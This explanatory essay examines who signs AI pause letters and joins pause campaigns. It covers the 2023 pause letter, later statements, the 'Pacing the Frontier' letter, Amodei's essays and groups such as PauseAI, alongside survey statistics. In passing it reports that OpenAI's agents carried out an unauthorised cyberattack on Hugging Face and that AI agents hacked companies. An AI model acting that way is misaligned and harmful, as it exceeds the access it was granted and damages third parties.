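# Who Calls for an AI Pause, and How Views of AI Risk Differ Between Experts and the Public

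## The claim and the words it uses

An AI pause is a halt in the development of the most capable AI systems, known in the field as frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More open letters, campaign groups and many opinion polls have followed. Critics have also complained that the people calling for a pause come mostly from technology, and that people who know about government, war, religion or history are missing.

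Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made this complaint almost at once. In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he remarked on how few fields the signers came from and asked, "Where were the clergy, the politicians, the historians, and so on?" The post gives no day of the month, but it almost certainly dates from Thursday 30 March. Cowen filed it under March 2023, and in it he responds to both the letter and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand, made in the last days of that month, that states be willing to bomb rogue data centres.

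Cowen's charge of narrowness was that the people most worried about AI could handle only some kinds of argument. He compared them to the public health authorities of the pandemic, who he thought had expertise but little feel for how social processes fit together. He was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had attacked his views on AI risk. He objected to more than the list of signers. In Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023), from the same days, he asked whether regulators could do the job, what a pause would do to American security, and whether a temporary measure would ever end.

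Two months later Cowen made a similar but distinct complaint about a one-sentence statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, a Bloomberg column of June 2023, he noted that the best-known signers lived on the West Coast, with hardly anyone from the Midwest or the South, and asked where the community bankers and the owners of car dealerships were. His March complaint was about missing fields of knowledge, while this one was about missing constituencies, the people a member of Congress listens to. Adding a historian at Berkeley would help with the first complaint but not the second.

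Whether any such gap counts against the advocates' case is a separate question. Cowen himself granted on Marginal Revolution in April 2023 that a lack of refereed papers on extreme AI risk did not make the claims about it wrong. But the complaint needs clarifying before anyone can test it, because the people on these lists do not all want the same thing, "technology" has no obvious boundary, and "mostly" can mean at least two things.

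### Five positions

A person worried about AI may hold any of these:

1. AI might cause a catastrophe.
2. Reducing that risk should be a priority.
3. AI should develop more slowly.
4. Frontier development should pause.
5. Governments should prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, until some condition holds.

"Catastrophe" can refer to several risks that surveys measure separately. *Extinction risk* is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans, though some surveys also include the permanent disempowerment of humanity. *Catastrophic risk* is the probability of very large harm short of extinction, and the threshold varies by survey. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside human control, whether or not disaster follows.

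Someone can accept one claim on the list without accepting the next. A budget official might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand, doubt that any programme on offer would lower it much, and fund pandemic preparation instead. She thinks AI might cause a catastrophe but does not consider it a priority. Some people in the real debate hold similar views. *AI 6 Agents of Change*, a newsletter issue from April 2023, describes how Chase Hasbrouck sorted the debate into camps. One camp, the "pragmatists", agrees that AI might kill everyone but thinks people should build it anyway.

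The signers of the extinction statement said that mitigating the risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many were executives and engineers at the companies building the systems, and they went on building them. As Cowen pointed out, the obvious retort is to ask why they don't just stop. He also gave the answer, which he thought legitimate but politically hopeless: a person may stay because someone less responsible would take the job. That is a consistent view. It makes the risk a priority without implying that the signer's own company, or even the industry, should go slower. (Some signers may well have wanted a slowdown too. Their signatures on that sentence can't tell us.)

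Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down without pausing. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei had called in September 2026 for a global slowdown so that work on preventing harm could keep up with gains in capabilities. In the same passage, Amodei promised that "Progress will still seem fast".

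Some people also decline to call for a pause for tactical reasons. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the world is far from prepared for even early versions of models that could cause a catastrophe, but warns that campaigning for a pause now might produce only a partial one, binding in some countries but not others. Someone with this view could score as high as the most committed protester on any scale of concern and still never sign a pause letter.

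The signers of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence wanted the prohibition to stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that the development would be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A signer of the 2023 letter need not want that. The letter's six-month request covered only the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, and a person could support it to let safety testing catch up, then be content to see training resume. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but would give academics just enough time to get their GPT-4 papers into conferences before the next model made them obsolete. A person can also want superintelligence banned without objecting to a somewhat better chatbot next year.

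Some documents are hard to classify as calls for a pause. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought so many employees could sign because they could do so while believing it was too early to intervene. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* treats the letter as, in effect, a request for a pause button. It welcomes that request but judges it wholly inadequate, because it wants the whole project stopped. A person who rejects a moderate demand may therefore be an opponent or may want much more than the demand asks for.

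### Who counts as an advocate, and who as a technologist

A *pause advocate* is someone who publicly calls for a halt to frontier AI development, for a time or until a condition is met, whether by signing a statement, joining a group or campaigning. A *slowdown supporter* is someone who says, usually in a poll, that AI should develop more slowly. Slowdown supporters may not want a halt, and most will never act on their view beyond answering the question.

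Whether someone counts as a pause advocate depends on what they ask for, not on whether they have signed an open letter about AI. Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 letter because he thought six months was far too little, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, but he is a pause advocate because he has publicly called for a much longer shutdown. Cowen is not a pause advocate, although Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists him among the signers of "We Must Act Now", a statement about what AI may do to the economy. The economics writer Noah Smith declined to sign that statement because he wanted to know exactly what the actions were, as he explained in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). Signing *Pacing the Frontier* does not by itself make the employees behind it pause advocates either. The signers of the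 superintelligence statement do qualify, though less clearly than those of the 2023 letter, because they want to halt one line of frontier development.

A *technologist* is someone whose work is building, researching or running software or AI. *AI researchers*, who do original research on AI methods or systems, are a small part of that group. Most technologists do other work, such as writing payroll software or maintaining networks. An *AI company employee* is anyone employed by a company that develops AI, including people who aren't technologists, such as a lawyer at OpenAI. Some AI researchers, such as machine learning professors who work only for a university, are not AI company employees.

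Journalists and pollsters often use the labels interchangeably. The headline of Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* calls all the July 2026 signers researchers, but the article's opening sentence correctly describes them as employees. When the polling company YouGov tested support for the six-month pause in 2023, it told respondents that "technology leaders" had signed the letter, so the question itself presented the pause as a technologists' cause.

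Some people, such as technology investors, are hard to place under any definition of "technologist". Axios calls Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt technologists, which is fair, since Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and Schmidt ran Google. Investing alone does not make someone a technologist. *AI 6 Agents of Change* reproduces a passage in which Arram Sabeti describes himself as an investor in two companies working towards artificial general intelligence and a friend of dozens of researchers at the leading laboratories, and says the prospect scares him. If the suspicion is that the demand for a pause comes from one social world, a count by occupation would miss that Sabeti belongs to it.

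A philosopher of AI presents the same difficulty in reverse. If she analyses arguments about machine minds at a university, she is not a technologist, and her signature adds another field to a list of signatories. But Cowen's March complaint was about kinds of argument, and a philosopher who has spent ten years in the same seminars as the engineers may add very few new ones. If she works at an AI company and writes the principles its engineers use to train a model, she is helping to build it, so the definition counts her as a technologist.

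An official who runs an AI programme at the Pentagon counts as a technologist in a tally by occupation and as a security official in a survey of security officials. Both classifications are reasonable, but anyone comparing the two groups has to put him in only one, or he will be counted as evidence on both sides.

### Two readings of "disproportionately"

The claim that pause advocates are disproportionately technologists can mean that technologists make up a large share of the advocates. People also take it to mean that a large share of technologists are advocates. These shares have different denominators, so one can be large while the other is tiny.

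In an invented group of 1,000 people, 50 are technologists. Five of those 50 are pause advocates, and so are 19 of the other 950.

| | Advocates | Not advocates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologists | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

Technologists are 5 of the 24 advocates, or 21%, and 5% of the population. Dividing the one by the other gives the *representation ratio*, a group's share among advocates over its share in a stated comparison population:

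20.8% ÷ 5% ≈ 4.2

Technologists are about four times as common among advocates as in the population (a ratio of 1 would mean they were equally common), so in that sense the charge is true. But "disproportionately technologists" does not mean that most advocates are technologists or that most technologists are advocates. Of the 24 advocates, 19 (79%) are not technologists, and 45 of the 50 technologists (90%) are not advocates.

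The ratio is also about 4.2 when calculated from the other direction, since 10% of technologists are advocates, compared with 2.4% of the whole population. A signature list gives the share of advocates who are technologists, and a survey of technologists gives the share who are advocates, so each can be used to check the other. Neither by itself shows what the rest of the profession thinks. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter in the newsletter of the AI education company deeplearning.ai, dismissed the six-month pause as "ill-advised", and a field can easily contain more people who agree with that view than people who sign.

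The figure can also change without anyone changing their views, because it depends on the comparison population and on who counts as a technologist. Comparing the same 24 advocates with university graduates would lower the ratio to 2.1 if 10% of graduates were technologists. Now suppose the 950 include ten technology investors, three of them advocates. Reclassifying all ten as technologists would make 8 of the 24 advocates technologists, against 6% of the population, and raise the ratio to 5.6.

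Cowen asked about groups that seemed to be absent, but the absence of a small profession is weak evidence. If 2 people in 1,000 were clergy (again an invented figure), a list of 24 names drawn at random would contain no clergy about 95% of the time, and a list of 1,000 would contain none about 14% of the time. The absence of a profession that size starts to become meaningful evidence only when a list runs to several thousand names.

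### Reading the surveys

Signature lists show who acted. For what people believe there are surveys, and a few terms keep coming up in them.

Suppose five experts give the chance of an AI catastrophe as 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72%. The *median*, the answer in the middle, is 5%. The *mean*, the sum divided by five, is 20%, mostly because of the 72% answer. Estimates of extinction risk very often include many low answers and a few very high ones, so a headline that uses the mean sounds far more alarming than one that uses the median.

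A third summary is the *share above a threshold*. Two of the five experts, 40%, gave at least 10%. The best-known figure of this kind in 2023, which Sabeti quotes above, was that 48% of 738 machine learning researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The 48% includes researchers who answered 10% and so think there is a 90% chance of no disaster, though the figure is easy to misremember as "half of AI researchers expect disaster".

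Who answered a survey matters as much as how the pollster sums up the answers. A *representative sample* resembles the population because the pollster drew respondents at random or weighted their answers by traits such as age and education. A *convenience sample* consists of whoever was within reach, through contacts, a mailing list or the membership of an association. Sabeti's report that almost all of his researcher friends are worried relies on a convenience sample. It may be accurate about his friends, but it can't show what researchers in general think, and asking more friends would not fix that. Surveys of diplomats or officers often have to use convenience samples because no pollster has a full list of such people to draw from.

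The last term is *non-response*. Suppose a pollster writes to 1,000 researchers, 200 reply, and 100 of those are worried, so the published figure is 50%. If only one in ten of the 800 who didn't reply is worried, the true figure is 18%. A low response rate doesn't bias the result if the people who reply think like the people who don't. But worried people may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about AI risk, or people who find the subject silly may throw it away. You can't tell from the replies alone whether this happened, so a careful pollster checks whether the 200 differ from the 800 in something known about everyone on the mailing list, such as seniority or country.

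## Who signed the open letters

Most of the names in this debate come from four public texts. The Future of Life Institute organised two of them, the pause letter of March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, and both call for some kind of halt. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction (May 2023) and "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) call for less. Counting everyone who signed any of the four as a pause supporter would overstate the size of the pause camp and the share of AI executives in it.

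### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is best known for proposing a six-month pause. It also asks governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not stop quickly, and calls for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. Several early signers had doubts about the pause but signed because they supported other proposals in the letter.

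Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else heard of the letter only when asked to sign it. Struckman and Kupiec report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that the institute got hundreds of signatures by personally approaching researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication. After that, anyone could add a name on the website.

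Someone shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and the checks at first failed to stop malicious users from adding people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute said that it then improved its process, and it vouched for the names at the top of the list. According to its signature pages, signers of all its letters now confirm an email address, filters remove spam and duplicates, and a member of the vetting team reviews each entry. The institute labels a name "verified" only if it has dealt with the person directly or the person has announced the signature in public, and it does not mention checking job titles.

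The number of signers is uncertain. On 29 March 2023, Fortune reported more than 1,100 (Kahn, 2023). Less than two months later, Struckman and Kupiec put the figure above 50,000, but the institute's own page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Perhaps the larger number included submissions that later failed the checks. The figure of 31,810 is safer to use because the institute still publishes it.

The institute said within days of publication that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. Nobody seems to have published a count of the whole list by occupation, and these two figures can't replace one, because the chief executives may run companies in any industry and the professors may teach any subject. The two groups make up about a tenth of the 31,810 signatories, though more of both must have signed later, and the institute does not describe the rest. So nobody can calculate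 a representation ratio for technologists from what the institute has released.

Kahn's early report led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and also mentioned Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI. All three come from the tech industry, which is awkward for a letter that says decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, another early report, adds the historian and bestselling author Yuval Noah Harari, the American politician and former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and people from think tanks. Neither report mentions any clergy. When Cowen asked where the historians and politicians were, at least one of each had signed, though he could fairly reply that one person does not represent a profession.

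### What the early signers wanted

Struckman and Kupiec were computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they wrote their study, which was not peer reviewed, for a course in the spring of 2023. They emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed. These were the first hundred with a public email address, plus nearly everyone on the early list with a connection to MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 of them in interviews. The students offered two online questionnaires to people who had no time for an interview. The interviewees read and approved how the paper presents them.

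Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

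They signed anyway because they all thought AI was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some wanted to influence developers. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said the letter helped companies justify being cautious in a race that no company wanted to leave on its own. Others wanted to influence regulators, who the roboticist Alan Winfield said would make a difference where a thousand signatures would not. Many also hoped the public would start paying attention.

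Struckman and Kupiec evidently mean to say that most of these signers did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. But their wording, "nor did a large majority," would also be true if half of them did, and the paper gives no number. Neither questionnaire included a question about extinction. The closest questions were whether a moratorium was necessary, whether AI would do more good than harm, and whether accidental misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) was a bigger worry than malicious use. James Koppel, a clear exception to the general mood, was extremely worried about existential risk and argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, nobody should build it.

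The rest talked mostly about other concerns, such as misinformation, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. Several disliked the prospect of computer scientists from similar backgrounds designing systems for cultures they knew little about. The interviews count slightly against Cowen's complaint about narrow kinds of argument, because they cover economics, psychology and politics, though the signers may not have handled those subjects well. They do little to weaken his claim about professions. The group included law professors and a philosopher, but Struckman and Kupiec describe most of its members as "technologists and enthusiasts first".

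One cannot generalise very far from these 37 people. They were early signers, many of whom the institute had courted personally, and they were the quarter who answered a student's email. MIT is heavily over-represented. The tens of thousands who signed later may have been either more frightened or less. Even with so few people, the study establishes that a signature is a poor guide to the signer's position. Perilli counts as a pause advocate because of what he signed, but he told the students he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

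### The sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 made extinction risk a priority but requested no pause and no law.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* opens its list of notable signers with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It then lists people who wrote the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence, deep learning and reinforcement learning, followed by three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. An organiser who leads with these names wants journalists to see that the people who know the technology best are worried about it, which a religious leader's signature would not show. Technologists are therefore prominent among the best-known signers because of the list's purpose, though Cowen saw their prominence as a political weakness.

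Chief executives rarely suggest that their industry might kill everyone, and Altman's signature shows that the idea also appeals to some people who build AI systems. However, the sentence he signed did not commit OpenAI to anything. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, went further and signed the pause letter as well. He told Struckman and Kupiec that he wanted strong regulation of industry but not of research, a position that neither text states.

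### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its second major open letter on 22 October 2025, and it had clearly looked for different kinds of signers this time. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the presence of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Donald Trump's movement. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

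We can test that at least for the prominent signers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, identifies 25 signers. The institute's website now dates the page to March 2026. The table puts each signer in one group, based on the work they are best known for.

| Group | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
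| AI researchers and other technologists | 4 | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak |
| Scholars outside AI | 4 | Daron Acemoğlu, Yuval Noah Harari, John C. Mather, Frank Wilczek |
| Religious figures | 3 | Paolo Benanti, Walter Kim, Johnnie Moore |
| Retired military officers and former security officials | 3 | Mike Mullen, Susan Rice, Jon Wolfsthal |
| Entertainers | 3 | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am |
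| Political commentators | 2 | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Politicians | 1 | Mary Robinson |
| Others | 5 | Mark Beall, Richard Branson, Beatrice Fihn, Prince Harry, Meghan Markle |

Technologists make up 4 of the 25, or 16%. Clergy and other religious figures, politicians, entertainers, and people from the military or security world together make up another 10. Some of the classifications are debatable. Bannon worked in the White House, and Prince Harry was an army officer for ten years, though he was not asked to sign for that reason. Beall is among the "others" because the release doesn't give his occupation. Of the three security figures, only Mullen, an admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was a career officer. Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Wolfsthal was a senior director on the National Security Council. The count of one politician is too low,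 since Castanet reports that several British and European parliamentarians also signed.

The statement answers Cowen's question about clergy, politicians and historians, if the question is taken literally. Its signatories include two evangelical leaders, the friar who advises the Pope on AI, a former president of Ireland, and Harari again. It also partly answers his later complaint about people a member of Congress listens to, because evangelical leaders and conservative broadcasters have large American followings. The 25 signatories still include no community bankers, car dealers or serving American politicians. The following September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws signed *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which called recent incidents of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot.

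I doubt whether the new signers brought many new arguments, which was the deeper part of Cowen's March complaint.

The release quotes Moore, Gordon-Levitt and Harari, who all call for building AI tools for particular problems but not superintelligence. The institute takes the same position in nearly the same words. Kim and Wolfsthal add points from their fields. Kim asks for "morally informed parameters", and Wolfsthal discusses AI like a weapon that nobody should release until its owners are sure they can control it.

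The two lists are also hard to compare because their makeup depends on who was asked to sign. If an organiser writes to 800 technologists and 200 other people, and a quarter of each group signs, technologists will make up 80% of the list. If she writes to 200 technologists and 800 others, and a quarter of each group signs again, technologists will make up 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The same institute ran both campaigns. The first list may have looked narrow because the institute had a narrow range of contacts, and the second may look broad because it had since widened that range. The staff who write a press release then select again, choosing the names that show the most variety.

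A list of signatories like this shows that at least one senior military figure, Mullen, wants superintelligence prohibited, but not what share of admirals agree with him. The 2025 statement he signed also differs from the letter Cowen was discussing. Russell, who signed both, said the 2025 statement was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Some of the clergy and officials who signed it might have refused to sign a pause on ordinary chatbots.

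Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* online, and the latest totals conflict. The institute's main website showed 134,015 signatures on 3 August 2026, the same figure as in mid-June. The statement's own page showed 71,390 in late July, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute does not explain the difference. Both totals are far above the 2023 letter's 31,810, but neither is broken down by occupation, so the 25 prominent names in the table are little guide to who the other signatories are.

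### Pacing the Frontier

Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for tools to pace automated AI research. Its list of signers therefore cannot show whether people outside technology are worried too.

A plain-text copy of the list from 28 July 2026, the day of publication, has 1,134 signers. Anthropic employed 533 of them (47%), OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. More people signed over the following days, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes a later count of 1,324. *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo*, a report in the Argentine newspaper El Patagónico, found no signers from Musk's company SpaceXAI.

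Of the first 100 people on the copied list, 75 give a job title as well as an employer. Judging by title alone, 68 of those 75 do research, engineering or security work or lead teams that do, and the other seven work in general management, strategy, policy, consulting or programme coordination. This sorting is rough, because "member of technical staff" covers many different jobs at these companies. Joe Carlsmith, for example, uses that title and is a philosopher. The first 100 are also not typical of the signers, because the website listed prominent people first. The top twelve are all founders, vice-presidents, or chiefs or heads of something. Signers further down the list include a recruiter, an account executive, a content producer and a labour economist.

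Signing probably took less courage than one might think. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Zvi reproduces a statement in which the company endorses the effort. Fortune (2026) noted that senior executives were among the signers, and an engineer who signs what her chief scientist has signed is hardly defying her employer. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's total, withheld their names. Readers cannot check who they are, but some of them must have seen a risk in signing.

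The text was mild enough for people with quite different views to support. Leo Gao of OpenAI and the company itself are both on record as supporting the same sentence. Gao left a comment, which Shivam quotes, saying that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow it down. OpenAI said in its statement only that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

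By the summer of 2026, more than a thousand insiders at competing firms had signed the letter, which said that AI development might outrun human control and that the means to slow it should exist. This answered an objection that the earlier lists had left open in 2023, that the laboratory heads had signed a vague sentence about extinction and that the people calling for restraint were mostly outside the companies. Axios describes the earlier campaign as the work of AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, which differs from Cowen's account. It is unknown how many of the signatories' colleagues agree with them. Anthropic's 533 names could mean that its staff are more worried than Google's, or that the letter circulated more thoroughly there.

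### Amodei's essay and the replies

About six weeks after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Amodei (2026), one of its signers, went well beyond it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that the industry should slow its improvement of AI models now. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons. AI systems are getting better at developing more advanced AI, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

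Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators continuing access so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked development. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they could, though he conceded that verifying compliance would be hard. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own.

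Amodei is a technologist who wants AI to develop more slowly, but his company keeps building it, which makes him hard to classify. Under the definitions used here, he is a slowdown supporter rather than a pause advocate, so he doesn't count as evidence that pause advocates are mostly technologists. It would still be odd to leave him out, because he has done more than most signers of the pause letter to put slowing AI on the political agenda.

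Whether Amodei's position is consistent depends on whether careful work can make the risk small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel from November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, a careful company can reduce the danger by staying at the frontier, showing that safe practice is worthwhile and getting its rivals to follow, and a slower pace gives it time to do so. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. In Zvi's view, the company's best practice is still woefully inadequate, and by racing towards superintelligence it induces others to race too. The two men agree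 about a great deal, but they disagree about whether anybody yet knows how to build AI safely, and readers can't learn that from who signed a letter.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that some readers took the chief executive's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, while others thought it asked for far too little. He adds that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. A coordinated slowdown might benefit whichever company is ahead when it starts. But slower progress would also give both companies less to sell, and a chief executive who wanted only to advertise could have chosen a safer message than a warning that his industry is moving too fast.

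Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, within a day of Amodei. By September Coxon had resigned, while Amodei continued to run the company. Alberto credits Coxon's public warning with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream just before Amodei's essay came out.

Alberto reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, and that Altman promised OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. These statements did not commit any of them to slow down alone. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and now ran an AI company himself.

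Some politicians are missing from the lists of signatories because they have heard the case for slowing AI development and oppose it. Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance. Critics who notice that politicians are missing tend to assume instead that nobody invited them, or that the organisers could not make the case in terms that appeal to politicians.

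## Who joins and backs the pause campaigns

Running a local group or protesting outside an office takes much more time than signing an open letter, so the people who found, fund and turn up for the campaigns are a better guide to who wants a pause badly enough to work for it. Far more information exists about the founders than about anyone else involved.

### The organisations

PauseAI calls itself the largest AI protest organisation. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is largely machine-written, describes him as a software entrepreneur. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, worked in deep learning for about ten years. The group wants a binding treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI worldwide. It says it has groups in more than 15 countries, receives about 200 volunteer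 applications a month, and spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. In late 2025, its website listed chapter leaders in countries including Nigeria, Kenya and Serbia.

The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, according to its organiser's account, *One year of PauseAI UK*. He reports that its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when he began working on it nearly full time, and that about 300 marched through London in February 2026. He also says attendance doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, the next big march, in November, should have drawn about 700 people. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports "hundreds", which is too vague to show whether the trend held.

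PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. Its founder, Holly Elmore, trained as an evolutionary biologist. In a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, she budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries and less than $40,000 for everything else. The money was meant to fund quarterly protests, monthly leafleting and visits to elected officials.

Other groups use more confrontational methods. StopAI wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, and two men did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Dazed (2025) reported that one of the London strikers, Michaël Trazzi, had worked in AI for three years, and that the other, Sheremet, had dropped out of a master's degree in AI after deciding that the main problem was not technical.

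Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, whose rallies vary widely in size. In September, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) covered a weekday rally of about two dozen people. About 150 gathered in the city on a Saturday in November, according to an Agence France-Presse story published by zougla.gr (*Σαν Φρανσίσκο*, 2026), and the group had announced rallies in some 20 cities. In March it demanded that each AI company's chief executive commit to pausing if everyone else did. By November it wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty prohibiting superintelligence.

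The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI try to persuade people but don't recruit them to march. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, long considered persuading the public a distraction. It has since changed course, and in May 2026 it proposed a draft agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns against building superintelligence and pays popular video makers to cover the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. These view counts don't measure how many people support ControlAI.

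### What is known about the members

Nobody seems to have published a survey or an ethnography of the members of any of these groups, so there are no figures for their occupations, education, ages or sex. *Go Mobilize*, a study of the European protests against genetically modified crops, noted some years ago that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work, and research on who attends them is just as scarce.

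The evidence on who joins consists of a handful of reporters' impressions and organisers' guesses, which conflict. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the crowd at the San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white, and puts turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. At the London march a few weeks earlier, the reporter for Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* met a musician, three picture-book authors and illustrators, and many people worried about data centres and water. Those the reporter asked had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had filled the headlines all week.

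The two crowds probably differed because different groups had invited them. PauseAI organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a new British group concerned with the harm AI does now. The PauseAI organiser says the two groups' supporters turned out in equal numbers, so a head count at that march would tell us little about PauseAI's own members. He says a large fraction of PauseAI's members had never campaigned for anything before, but he gives no number.

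Some volunteers describe themselves in the LessWrong discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an appeal for funds by PauseAI. One is a maths teacher and a founding director of PauseAI Australia, and another volunteer there works in IT automation. With the musician, the three illustrators, and a former software engineer and a student at the November rally in San Francisco, that makes eight people with a stated occupation, two of whom have worked in software. We can't use these eight to estimate how many supporters work in software. Three of them came together, and reporters tend to quote participants with a colourful story, such as the illustrator who spent six hours making a flag, even if they also met many programmers.

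There is a little more evidence about why people join. The maths teacher guesses that about half of those who join PauseAI Australia care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. But all three marchers Yeni Şafak quotes from the November march in London, aged 24, 33 and 60, talked about extinction.

PauseAI began on a Discord server. Its chapters recruit by handing out leaflets and signing people up at talks. The German chapter looks for local leaders partly among effective altruists and people already working on AI safety. If other chapters do the same, the organisers will come from a narrower group than the people who attend their marches, which is another reason not to assume that members resemble their leaders.

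### Effective altruists and rationalists

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The rationalists are an overlapping community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. Many technical people first met the arguments about extinction through one of these communities. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper on the quarrels among AI's critics, says the people who work on keeping AI under control come largely from them.

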